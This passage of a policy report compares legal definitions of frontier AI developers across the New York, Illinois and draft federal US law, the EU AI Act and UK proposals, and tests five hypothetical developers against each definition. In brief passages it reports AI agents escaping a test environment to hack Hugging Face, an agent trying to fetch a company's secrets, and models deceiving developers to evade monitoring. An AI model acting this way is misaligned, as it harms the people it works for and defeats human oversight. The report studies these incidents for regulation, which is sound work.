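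Removing the cost floor makes the class larger as computing gets cheaper, because a company that manages a 10^26 training run for $60 million is now a frontier developer. The new revenue test reduces the number of companies that have every duty. A start-up that spent $150 million on such a run and had $200 million in revenue would have had every duty under the first version, but now has only those of the lower tier.

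The amendments also removed the first version's prohibition on large developers deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

Cooley adds that the amendments removed an annual outside audit and a section protecting employees from retaliation. Neither appears in S. 6953-B, the version that the amending law repeals, so these provisions may come from an earlier draft. California's legislature, by contrast, did remove an audit requirement from its bill.

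New York still differs from California in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The law exempts universities in the state when they do academic research, and it has no whistleblower protections of its own. It also gives broad rulemaking powers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and that office can consider further reporting requirements without new legislation. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm DWT, describes the department as a leader in cybersecurity enforcement.

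Large frontier developers will also have to register in New York. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, they cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its contacts and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more of it. The company must renew it at least every two years. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, though the Attorney General can also seek larger penalties for missing documents.

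The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed. Outsiders will be able to see which companies accept that they belong to New York's upper tier, whereas in the EU they still have to guess from estimates of training compute. A company that disputes its status and does not file will not appear on the list.

### Illinois: annual outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. It was the third such state law and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It combines New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and registration system with whistleblower protections like California's.

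A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

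The audit tests whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail but does not have to decide whether the framework would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. A company with an undemanding framework could pass if the document covered the required topics and the company followed it. The audit still addresses a weakness of the Californian model, in which the state has little way of knowing whether a developer follows its framework.

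Illinois also made it harder for a weaker federal rule to replace its own. California and New York can allow developers to meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois offers an exemption from its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

Illinois's registration requirement and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements follow a year later, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DWT argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers offer their models across the country. This is already close to true for the definition of the class, because a large frontier developer in one of these states will almost always be one in the other two.

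### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the draft is 269 pages long and has four other sponsors, two from each party. Most of it covers topics such as workforce training and research, but its first part would create a federal class of frontier developers.

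The draft uses the states' thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and adds a lower limit. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, a company would need gross revenue above $50 million to be a frontier developer. Below that figure, it could train a frontier model without having to publish anything about it or report a serious accident. Few companies with so little revenue can afford such a training run, but a new laboratory with wealthy investors and no product could. Under the state laws, the same laboratory would be a frontier developer from the day it starts training.

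Other definitions in the draft differ from the states'. Catastrophic risk would not have to arise from a single incident, so the draft could cover damage that builds up over many smaller events. A critical safety incident would not have to involve actual harm, so a developer might have to report stolen parameters before anyone was hurt. But the draft leaves out the states' category of models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring.

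Many of the draft's duties follow California's, including the framework, the reports on new models and the 15-day deadline for incidents. The main addition is a licensing system for auditors, known in the draft as independent verification organisations. Large frontier developers would have to hire one within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the auditor would check compliance and also judge whether the framework achieved an acceptable level of risk reduction. The second task goes beyond what Illinois requires. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and could revoke their licences if they lost their independence or used obsolete methods.

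Large frontier developers would have to give the maintainers of widely used, critical open-source software access to AI models for cybersecurity work, another duty that the states do not impose.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Not law |
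| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million |
| Revenue test for the upper tier | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audit of large developers | No | No | Every year | Every six months, by a licensed auditor |
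| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year | No |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million for each day |

The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably include most of the three laws in the table. This provision has caused much of the controversy around the draft. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic commission on AI also considered the draft inadequate to the scale of the problem.

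Obernolte and Trahan presented the June draft as the start of a discussion. A later text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), dated 22 July, keeps the catastrophic risk thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It also adds a tier for a "very large frontier developer", and a licensed auditor would assess such a developer's framework and precautions. None of the state laws has this tier. Neither the June draft nor the July text appears to have become law by early December 2026.

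### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

A few days before the House draft appeared, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. Certain frontier developers can share a model with the government before its public release so that agencies can assess its implications for national security and cybersecurity. The order calls the models in this scheme "covered frontier models".

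The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump, followed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A company becomes a member by signing, regardless of its compute or revenue, and a developer that exceeds every threshold in the state laws can stay out.

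On 3 December, the White House announced the first deadlines under the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire them. The auditors will, however, start work before the minimum standards are due.

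The six include Meta, which refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which signed it.

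## The UK: proposals without a legal definition

Britain has no law that defines a frontier model or a frontier developer. Since 2024, ministers, peers and backbench MPs have proposed several ways to regulate the companies that build the most capable models, but Parliament has not enacted any of them.

### The promised bill

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. The new government was more cautious in the King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans two weeks after the election. It said only that it would seek suitable legislation to place requirements on those developing "the most powerful" models. "Most powerful" is a relative term, like the definition in the Seoul commitments, and the government did not say how it would decide which models qualified.

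Officials then drafted a short bill to make compulsory the testing that some developers already allow the government's AI Security Institute to do voluntarily. Ministers put it aside in 2025. According to press reports at the time, they did not want to get ahead of the Trump administration or make Britain less attractive to AI companies, and they talked instead of a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. That bill has not appeared, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill. The government never published the draft testing bill, so outsiders do not know which developers it would have covered.

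Ministers have since relied on laws written for other purposes. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety among the rules that already apply to AI systems. These rules depend on what a company does with data, customers or users, and they impose no separate duties on the developers of the most capable models.

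### What the AI Security Institute can do

The AI Security Institute is a government research body that was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests powerful models, and American developers let it examine some of theirs before release (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

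This access gives ministers evidence they could not easily get elsewhere. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes the Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to less than five months.

But the Institute cannot require any of this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, set out the limits in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the Institute will see a new model before release or hear about incidents, and nobody has to act if its assessment differs from the company's. A developer that released a model against the Institute's advice would not break any law on frontier AI. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can evaluate a model itself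 and restrict its availability.

In 2026, Lord Tarassenko, an engineer in the House of Lords, tabled three amendments on statutory powers for the Institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. He attached them to a cybersecurity bill because there was no AI bill to amend.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Since 2018, regulations have required British providers of essential services, such as energy and water, to protect their computer systems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates those regulations. It extends them to data centres and managed IT providers and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to IT Pro. The government introduced the bill in the Commons in November 2025, and it moved to the Lords in June 2026. In July 2026, the minister told peers that the government regulated only where it had to, according to Westminster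 Brief.

AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, were a late addition to the bill. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that many people see the hack as the reason for the late addition. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security.

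The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The Lords added AI agents to the bill, and MPs debated it in November. On 30 November the government still planned to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law by early December.

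### Two readings of the AI amendment

Commentators disagree about how much power the amendment would give the government. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that it would give ministers very broad discretion over AI companies anywhere in the world. Ministers could inspect the companies, test their platforms, make developers test their models, and sanction those that did not comply. Miller, who works for the security company HelmGuard, thinks the amendment does too little. He says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

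Both accounts may be partly right, because Miller describes when the power would arise and Smith describes what officials could do with it. An investigation after an incident could well involve inspecting a foreign developer and testing its model. Miller's account of the trigger is better supported, since he quotes the clause and his reading fits the purpose Telecompaper reports. If he is right, the government could not use the clause to demand access to a new model before release, which was the point of the shelved bill. The scope of an investigation may also depend on secondary legislation, the detailed rules ministers make under an Act. The government intends to write these rules later and consult the industry.

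Neither Smith nor Miller mentions a minimum level of compute or revenue. An agent built on a small model can also escape its user's control, so the clause could apply to a start-up as easily as to OpenAI. It is also unclear which company would have to answer the government's questions. Smith is concerned with the developer of the model, whereas Miller mostly discusses businesses that use agents and may not have trained a model.

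Ministers have not clarified what the clause would capture. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, Miller reports, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also points out that the clause would not cover near misses. One of HelmGuard's own agents tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, but the company's defences stopped the attempt. Because no incident followed, a company in that position could choose not to report it. The government said in October that it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

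### Becoming a critical supplier

A developer could also come under the bill because of its customers. Clause 12 lets a regulator designate a company as a "critical supplier" if it supplies the provider of an essential service and an incident affecting its systems could disrupt that service enough to significantly affect the economy or daily life. For example, if an electricity company bought access to a general-purpose model to help balance the grid, and a failure at the developer could cause blackouts, the energy regulator might designate the developer, which could then have cybersecurity duties of its own.

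Smith argues that the developer of an open-weight model could also be a critical supplier, but this is doubtful, at least under the wording the Lords considered in committee. Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed extending the clause to companies that supply an essential service through intermediaries. In UK Parliament's *Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*, they explained that this would let regulators look beyond "immediate contractual suppliers", which implies that the existing clause did not allow this. An electricity company that downloads a model for free usually has no contract with the developer. If it buys access to the model through a cloud provider, the cloud provider may be its only direct supplier.

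This route into regulation depends on how much an essential service relies on the supplier, so the group it covers could differ greatly from California's frontier developers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the provisions could apply to smaller providers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). The developer of the world's most capable model would be outside the group if no essential service relied on that developer. The duties would concern the security of the supplier's systems and would not require a developer to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

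Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment that would cover AI more directly. It would add AI products and services to the digital services, such as search engines, that the regulations already cover. In UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), she explains that she wanted to find out whether the definition covered large language models and chatbots. If it did, a company offering a chatbot would have duties because of that service, regardless of how much compute it had used for training.

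### Alex Sobel's proposals

The Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel has proposed giving the government more drastic powers. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes one of his proposals, an amendment to the cybersecurity bill that would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. They could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court.

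Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it. The duties would have applied to operators of British data centres, regardless of who had developed the models running there. A minister could have shut down a foreign model hosted in Britain, but would have had much less power over a model that served British users from abroad.

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a separate proposal, defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do and uses no compute figure. Unlike a compute threshold, this definition does not become outdated as training becomes more efficient, and it can cover small models that are dangerous enough.

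However, a developer cannot calculate future damage the way it can calculate training compute. It might not know whether the law applied until it had built the system, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted legal definitions to avoid this uncertainty. Experts could also disagree about what a finished system could do, and the developer would have a strong incentive to favour the lowest estimate. California's SB 53 also refers to large-scale harm, but to define the risks that developers must manage, not to decide which developers it covers.

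Sobel is a backbencher, and bills from backbenchers rarely become law unless the government supports them.

### The committee's call for a separate regulator

The Commons business committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the Institute would provide technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the requirements.

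According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the proposed powers would let the regulator require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks could not be controlled. The committee wanted these safeguards to apply during development, because a model can cause harm before release. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that companies had different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

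The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards. California's law already addresses some of them, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the risks of using models internally. The power to stop a dangerous model goes further than the three American state laws and is closer to the European Commission's enforcement powers. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for releases that a developer cannot reverse, such as open-weight releases.

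The committee was less precise about which developers the new law should cover. Its summary refers to "the most capable 'frontier' AI models" and to "AI developers", but gives no compute or revenue threshold. Some of the proposed powers apply to "high-risk" training and deployment, which would also need a definition. The first of the ten gaps is that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or set risk thresholds. If ministers filled that gap and based the regulator's powers on those thresholds, the British class would depend on what a model might do, as in Sobel's bill, and developers could find it hard to tell in advance whether they were covered.

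The committee also recommended a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Unless Parliament limited it to frontier developers, this duty could apply to thousands of companies that have never trained a large model. American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction develop the majority of the most advanced models, which the committee acknowledged as another difficulty.

### The government's case against a national law

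The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave this difficulty as his main argument against a new law. In early December 2026, a BBC interviewer asked him whether the law should force developers to allow independent testing of their models, as the shelved bill would have done. The head of MI6 had suggested the day before that developers must allow it.

According to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Reynolds replied that the most advanced work happens first in the United States and later in China, so no country could deal with it through its own law. He said Britain might lose access to models developed abroad if it compelled testing. He argued that having "no one to regulate" was just as bad as having all the companies and no regulation. Instead, he wanted Britain to prepare for the risks, work with its partners and build up its own AI industry. He suggested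 that people who wanted a law might be looking for "emotionally satisfying" steps.

Reynolds's argument depends on a prediction that some developers would withhold their models from Britain rather than comply. The EU has shown that a government can regulate foreign developers through their access to its market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed its Code of Practice. Britain is a smaller market, so it has less leverage. Smith, who also worries about access, cites research suggesting that developers already delay or withhold some models in Britain, though less often than in the EU.

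The risk would also depend on what the law required. Developers that already report incidents to California would probably not leave Britain over a requirement to send the UK government a similar report. Compulsory testing before release could delay a launch, so it would give developers a stronger reason to release elsewhere first.

The government has not ruled out legislation. Narayan said in October that it would legislate wherever necessary, Woollacott reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, objected that the measures he had announced placed no obligation on developers. The government's amendment to the cybersecurity bill may also affect foreign companies. If Smith is right about its scope, the amendment carries some of the risk that Reynolds warned about.

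Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international rules on AI. On 30 November he told MPs that the AI Security Institute believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI. IT Pro reports that he wants developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts to check how developers manage those risks.

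The United States and China are both in the G20, so a G20 agreement could cover the countries where, as Reynolds pointed out, frontier development takes place. But both governments would have to accept it. Burnham's proposals also don't specify which "developers" they mean.

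## Five developers tested against each definition

The table below compares the regimes by how they determine which developers they cover. Congress has two columns because the sponsors of the June 2026 draft later split it into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They put the draft's frontier rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

| | EU AI Act | California, New York, Illinois | June federal draft | FRONTIER Act | UK |
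|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules classify | The model | The developer, because of its model | The developer, because of its model | The developer, because of its model | Nothing yet |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | None |
| Size test | None | Revenue above $500 million for the upper tier | Revenue above $50 million to enter, $500 million for the upper tier | None to enter; revenue and AI spending for two upper tiers | None |
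| Can a developer contest its status? | Yes, with evidence about the model | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure | No status to contest |
| Can officials bring in a model below the threshold? | Yes, by designating it | Not without new legislation | Not without new legislation | No; they can only raise the thresholds | No threshold |

California's legislature considered a weaker form of the EU's power to designate smaller models. According to CSIS, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could have proposed a remedy, but regulating those developers would have required a new law.

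Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever their revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These tiers may still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a rewrite is under way, mainly to let stronger state laws survive, and that the new text is not yet public.

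The five developers are hypothetical companies that each sell one model in the EU, the US and the UK. None has affiliates, and the revenue figures are for the previous calendar year.

| Developer | EU AI Act | State laws | June federal draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 10^26 operations, $10 billion revenue | Systemic-risk duties | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Covered; tier depends on AI spending |
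| B: 2 × 10^26 operations, $40 million revenue | Systemic-risk duties | Frontier developer | Not covered | Covered; tier depends on AI spending |
| C: 4 × 10^25 operations, $2 billion revenue | Systemic-risk duties, unless it contests them successfully | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| D: 5 × 10^24 operations, distilled from a frontier model, $1 billion revenue | Basic duties; systemic-risk duties unclear | Not covered, unless it also trained the larger model | Not covered, unless it also trained the larger model | Not covered, unless it also trained the larger model |
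| E: retrains another firm's open-weight frontier model with half the original compute | Systemic-risk duties | Depends on the size of the original | Unclear | Depends on the size of the original |

The second table leaves out Britain because no law there imposes a duty on any of the five for having trained a powerful model. The testing bill that ministers shelved would probably have covered A, and perhaps B. Under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a regulator could designate any of the five as a critical supplier, so it might designate D because of its customers and not designate A.

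### A and B: models above both thresholds

A's model took thirty times the EU threshold in operations and three times the American one. A must notify the European Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. It could argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but this would be hard to show so far above the EU threshold. With $10 billion in revenue, A is also a large frontier developer in all three states, and would be one under the June draft.

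Under the FRONTIER Act, A's category depends on how much it has spent on developing AI over three years. If it has spent $10 billion, it is a very large frontier developer and needs a licensed auditor to judge whether its precautions are adequate. If it has spent $3 billion, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows the framework.

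If A has spent less than $1 billion, it has only the duties of the lowest tier. This could happen to a profitable company from another industry that had trained one frontier model. At the price Anderljung and colleagues assumed in 2023, about $100 million for 10^26 operations, computing for A's model would have cost about $300 million. California would require a framework from the same company because of its revenue.

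B, the start-up, has the same duties as A in the EU, which has no revenue test. B's maximum fine there is €15 million, more than a third of its annual revenue. All three states put B in their lower tier, and in California it faces no fine under SB 53 if it neglects its duties.

The June draft's $50 million revenue minimum would have excluded B. The FRONTIER Act has no such minimum, so B would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under the bill, any frontier developer could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also suspend any frontier developer's work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

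B could be a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act. The $50 million test covers 36 months, so B needs only a little more than $10 million from the two years before last year. If its investors have also paid for $1 billion of AI development in that period, B must write a framework and hire an auditor. The state laws would not require a framework until B's annual revenue passed $500 million.

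### C: a model between the two thresholds

C is in much the same position as Meta was with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. C's model is at four times the EU threshold, so C starts with the systemic-risk duties. To be released from them, C would have to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. It has a reasonable chance of doing so if more capable models are on the market.

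None of the American definitions covers C. Its $2 billion in revenue makes no difference, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained or begun to train a frontier model.

C could still enter the American class without releasing anything new. If it used more than another 6 × 10^25 operations to improve the same model, the total would exceed the 10^26 threshold. If it instead started a new training run that it intended to take past 10^26, it would become a large frontier developer in California that day.

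### D: a model distilled from a frontier model

The American definitions do not mention distillation. Under SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the compute count covers the original training run and any material modifications that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". An official could argue that distilling a model modifies it, but that reading is strained, because D trained a separate set of parameters and left the larger teacher model unchanged. Even if the argument succeeded, D would probably still fall outside the definition, since SB 53 also seems to require that the developer itself use more than 10^26 operations.

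The federal texts lead to the same result. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) counts a model's original training run and the changes its own developer makes to it. The FRONTIER Act mostly follows California's wording.

D would have been a borderline case under New York's original rule on distilled models, because its training run would have cost almost exactly the $5 million minimum at the 2023 price. Legislators later removed the rule, and CSIS suggests they did so because it would have missed small, powerful models that developers make without distillation.

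If D trained the teacher itself, the teacher already makes D a large frontier developer, but D's duties mostly concern its frontier models, and the distilled model is not one. California also requires a report when a developer releases "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which might describe a distilled version. SB 53 leaves the developer to explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so D would have considerable influence over whether it had to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would write the criteria.

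In the EU, D has the basic duties if its model generates text and can do a wide range of tasks. D used 5 × 10^24 operations to train the model, fifty times the 10^23 in the Commission's indicative test. The total exceeds 10^25 only if D has to add more than 5 × 10^24 operations to its own.

A recital to the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, which would include the teacher's outputs if D trained on them. This usually adds too little to matter. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of the six needed in training. If the teacher has 400 billion active parameters, it would have to produce about 6.3 trillion tokens to add another 5 × 10^24 operations:

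2 × (4 × 10^11) × (6.25 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting the teacher's own training would by itself put D's model over the Act's threshold, since a teacher that is a frontier model in the American sense took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Act does not specify whether to count it. The recital refers to activities intended to improve the model, which might describe a teacher that D built to distil, but hardly one that another company built for its own customers.

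Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, make a similar distinction, though they were not interpreting any particular law. They would count a teacher model as part of the same project if the developer trained it. They point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a cost of less than $6 million for its V3 model, excluding the cost of training R1, its teacher. They would also count queries that a developer buys from another company, using estimates if necessary, but not the training of open models it gets from others for free.

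D might also enter the EU's upper tier if the Commission treated distillation as a modification of the teacher. D would then become the provider of a modified systemic-risk model if it used more than a third of the teacher's compute. D used far less than that. But if D could not find out or estimate the teacher's compute, which is likely for a commercial model, the limit would fall to a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which D's model exceeds. D's status could therefore depend on whether a competitor publishes the teacher's compute, although it seems more natural to treat a model with its own parameters as a new model.

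The Commission could avoid these questions by designating D's model, if the model were capable or influential enough.

### E: a retrained open-weight model

Suppose the original open-weight model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and E used another 6 × 10^25. In the EU, E fairly clearly becomes the provider of the modified model, because it used half the original compute and the Commission's limit is a third. The original exceeded 10^25 operations, so the law presumes that E's version also has high-impact capabilities, and E takes on the full systemic-risk duties. Because the one-third limit is only indicative, E could still argue that its training did not significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or risks, for example if it only added a few languages.

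California's wording is harder to apply. The modified model is a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the specifications in the definition of a frontier model. There are two ways to read this:

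- E must itself have used more than 10^26 operations. It used 6 × 10^25, so it is not a frontier developer.
- The specifications include the rule that the original training run counts, so E can meet them with the help of another company's compute.

The first reading is better. Under the second, the words about what the person has used would have almost no effect, and a student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning an open-weight frontier model could become a frontier developer. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, so the ambiguity probably exists there too. It doesn't matter for E if the original model took more than 2 × 10^26 operations, because half of that is above the threshold and E qualifies on either reading. E's tier then depends on its revenue.

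SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, would clearly have covered E, which used twice the compute that the bill's fine-tuning rule required. Casper and colleagues would normally exclude the compute used to train an open model, partly because the model's history is often impossible to trace and partly because anyone can build on it. But they mention SB 1047's rule as an option for open models that have already passed a threshold.

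The federal texts are less clear than California's. The June draft does not refer to the compute the developer itself used. If further training counts as having "trained" a frontier model, E would be a frontier developer however little compute it used, provided its revenue was above $50 million. But the compute count includes only modifications by "the developer of such model", which may mean the company that trained the original. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, but does not specify whether compute used by another company counts.

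Both federal texts also count any "substantial modification" towards the total number of training operations, but oddly define it as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters.

### How far the classes overlap

Only A has the heavier duties under the EU, state and June federal rules alike. The EU treats B like A, but the states require little of it, so rules that cover the same companies do not always impose the same duties.

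Because the American threshold is ten times the EU's, most companies in the American class also belong to the European one. But a company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for its own researchers is a frontier developer in California and may not yet be a provider in the EU. A company whose model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train but performs poorly could persuade the European Commission to release it from the systemic-risk duties, whereas California has no procedure for such an exemption.

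Companies like C account for most of the difference between the classes. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed around fifteen notable models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and only three above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The count above 10^26 is probably too low, since many developers no longer disclose their training compute.

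## The case for a separate class

Researchers, legislators and some AI companies want separate rules for frontier developers. Anderljung and colleagues set out most of the case in 2023. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Newsom commissioned after his veto, found "systemic opacity" in the industry and recommended an approach of "trust but verify", but did not back any particular bill. Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the frontier bill, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to the law firm Akerman.

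Supporters make four main arguments: some dangers come from a model's general abilities rather than a particular use, harm can happen before release, only the developer has the necessary information and control, and a narrow class spares everyone else the extra rules. These arguments do not all justify the same class, because some apply to any company that trains a general-purpose model, whatever its size.

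### Dangers that no list of uses would include

Anderljung and colleagues thought that a list of regulated uses would always be incomplete for a general-purpose model. Nobody can test a model on every task it might perform, and its abilities can grow after release. For example, users discovered that language models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step, and developers later connected models to search engines and other tools.

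The most dangerous users, such as terrorists and hostile governments, are outside any regulated sector. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost very little, so many more people could misuse a model than build one.

The argument depends on developers not knowing in advance what their models will be able to do. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues left narrow models out of their definition, even dangerous ones. A company that trains a model to design toxic molecules knows what it is making, so it is easier to hold liable under existing law. This partly answers Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models. Such models may need rules, but different ones from those for a general-purpose model that develops an unexpected ability in chemistry.

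If the argument is right, it justifies duties on developers of general-purpose models. Whether it justifies duties only on the most advanced developers depends on timing. A model that surpasses all earlier ones is the most likely to surprise people, because nobody has experience with anything as capable. A model two years behind is more predictable but not necessarily safer. If the leading model of two years ago could help someone build a weapon, a cheaper model that has caught up with it probably can too. A class limited to frontier developers therefore covers those most likely to discover a new danger but misses those who later reproduce it.

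### Harm during testing

Use-based rules generally start to apply when somebody puts a system to use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had caused harm before that point.

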